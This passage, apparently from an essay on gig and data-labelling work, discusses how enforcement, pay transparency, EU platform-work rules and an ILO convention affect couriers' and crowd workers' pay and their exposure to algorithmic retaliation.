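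Enforcement seems to have done more for couriers in Italy. In 2026 a Milan court placed the Italian businesses of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. Deliveroo's Italian business would pay its workers 40 per cent more, according to a financial news service's headline. The investigators exposed the working conditions, but they could also impose consequences.

Monopsony theory also suggests that a requester with the power to set wages has little reason to raise them just because the public knows the figure. On this view, a Sama labeller earning $1.44 an hour who learned that OpenAI was paying $12.50 would have been angrier but would not have earned more.

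That is a little overstated, since a union would want to know what the client pays before asking for higher wages. Information can also help workers without a union, as Turkopticon's reviews did by helping them find requesters who paid more per hour.

Some of the new rules try to give workers bargaining power as well as information. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their automated systems, and to give workers a private channel where they can talk and organise. A channel that reached everyone on a platform would partly make up for the lack of a shared workplace, which Gray and Suri blamed for keeping pay down.

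One risk of a pay floor is that a platform required to pay Europeans a minimum wage could turn them away. The argument that a minimum wage can raise pay without reducing work under monopsony depends on the buyer being unable to get the same work from someone the rule does not cover. An international convention could reduce that problem if enough countries ratified it, but Convention 193 lets each government decide whether self-employed workers get a minimum wage.

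More visibility can also increase surveillance, since a vendor could use a record of unpaid time to punish slow workers. Buyers do not always need such a record, since the Fair Work script relied on workers' own estimates. The directive also prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' private conversations or emotional state, collect their data while they are not working or offering to work, or predict whether they will join a union.

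Retaliation can be harder to prove when software carries it out. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had reduced couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A crowd worker who complained and then saw fewer tasks would have trouble telling whether the platform was punishing them or had less work to offer. The worker could ask for a written explanation under Article 15 of the convention, but only if their country had ratified it and they already suspected that software had made the decision.
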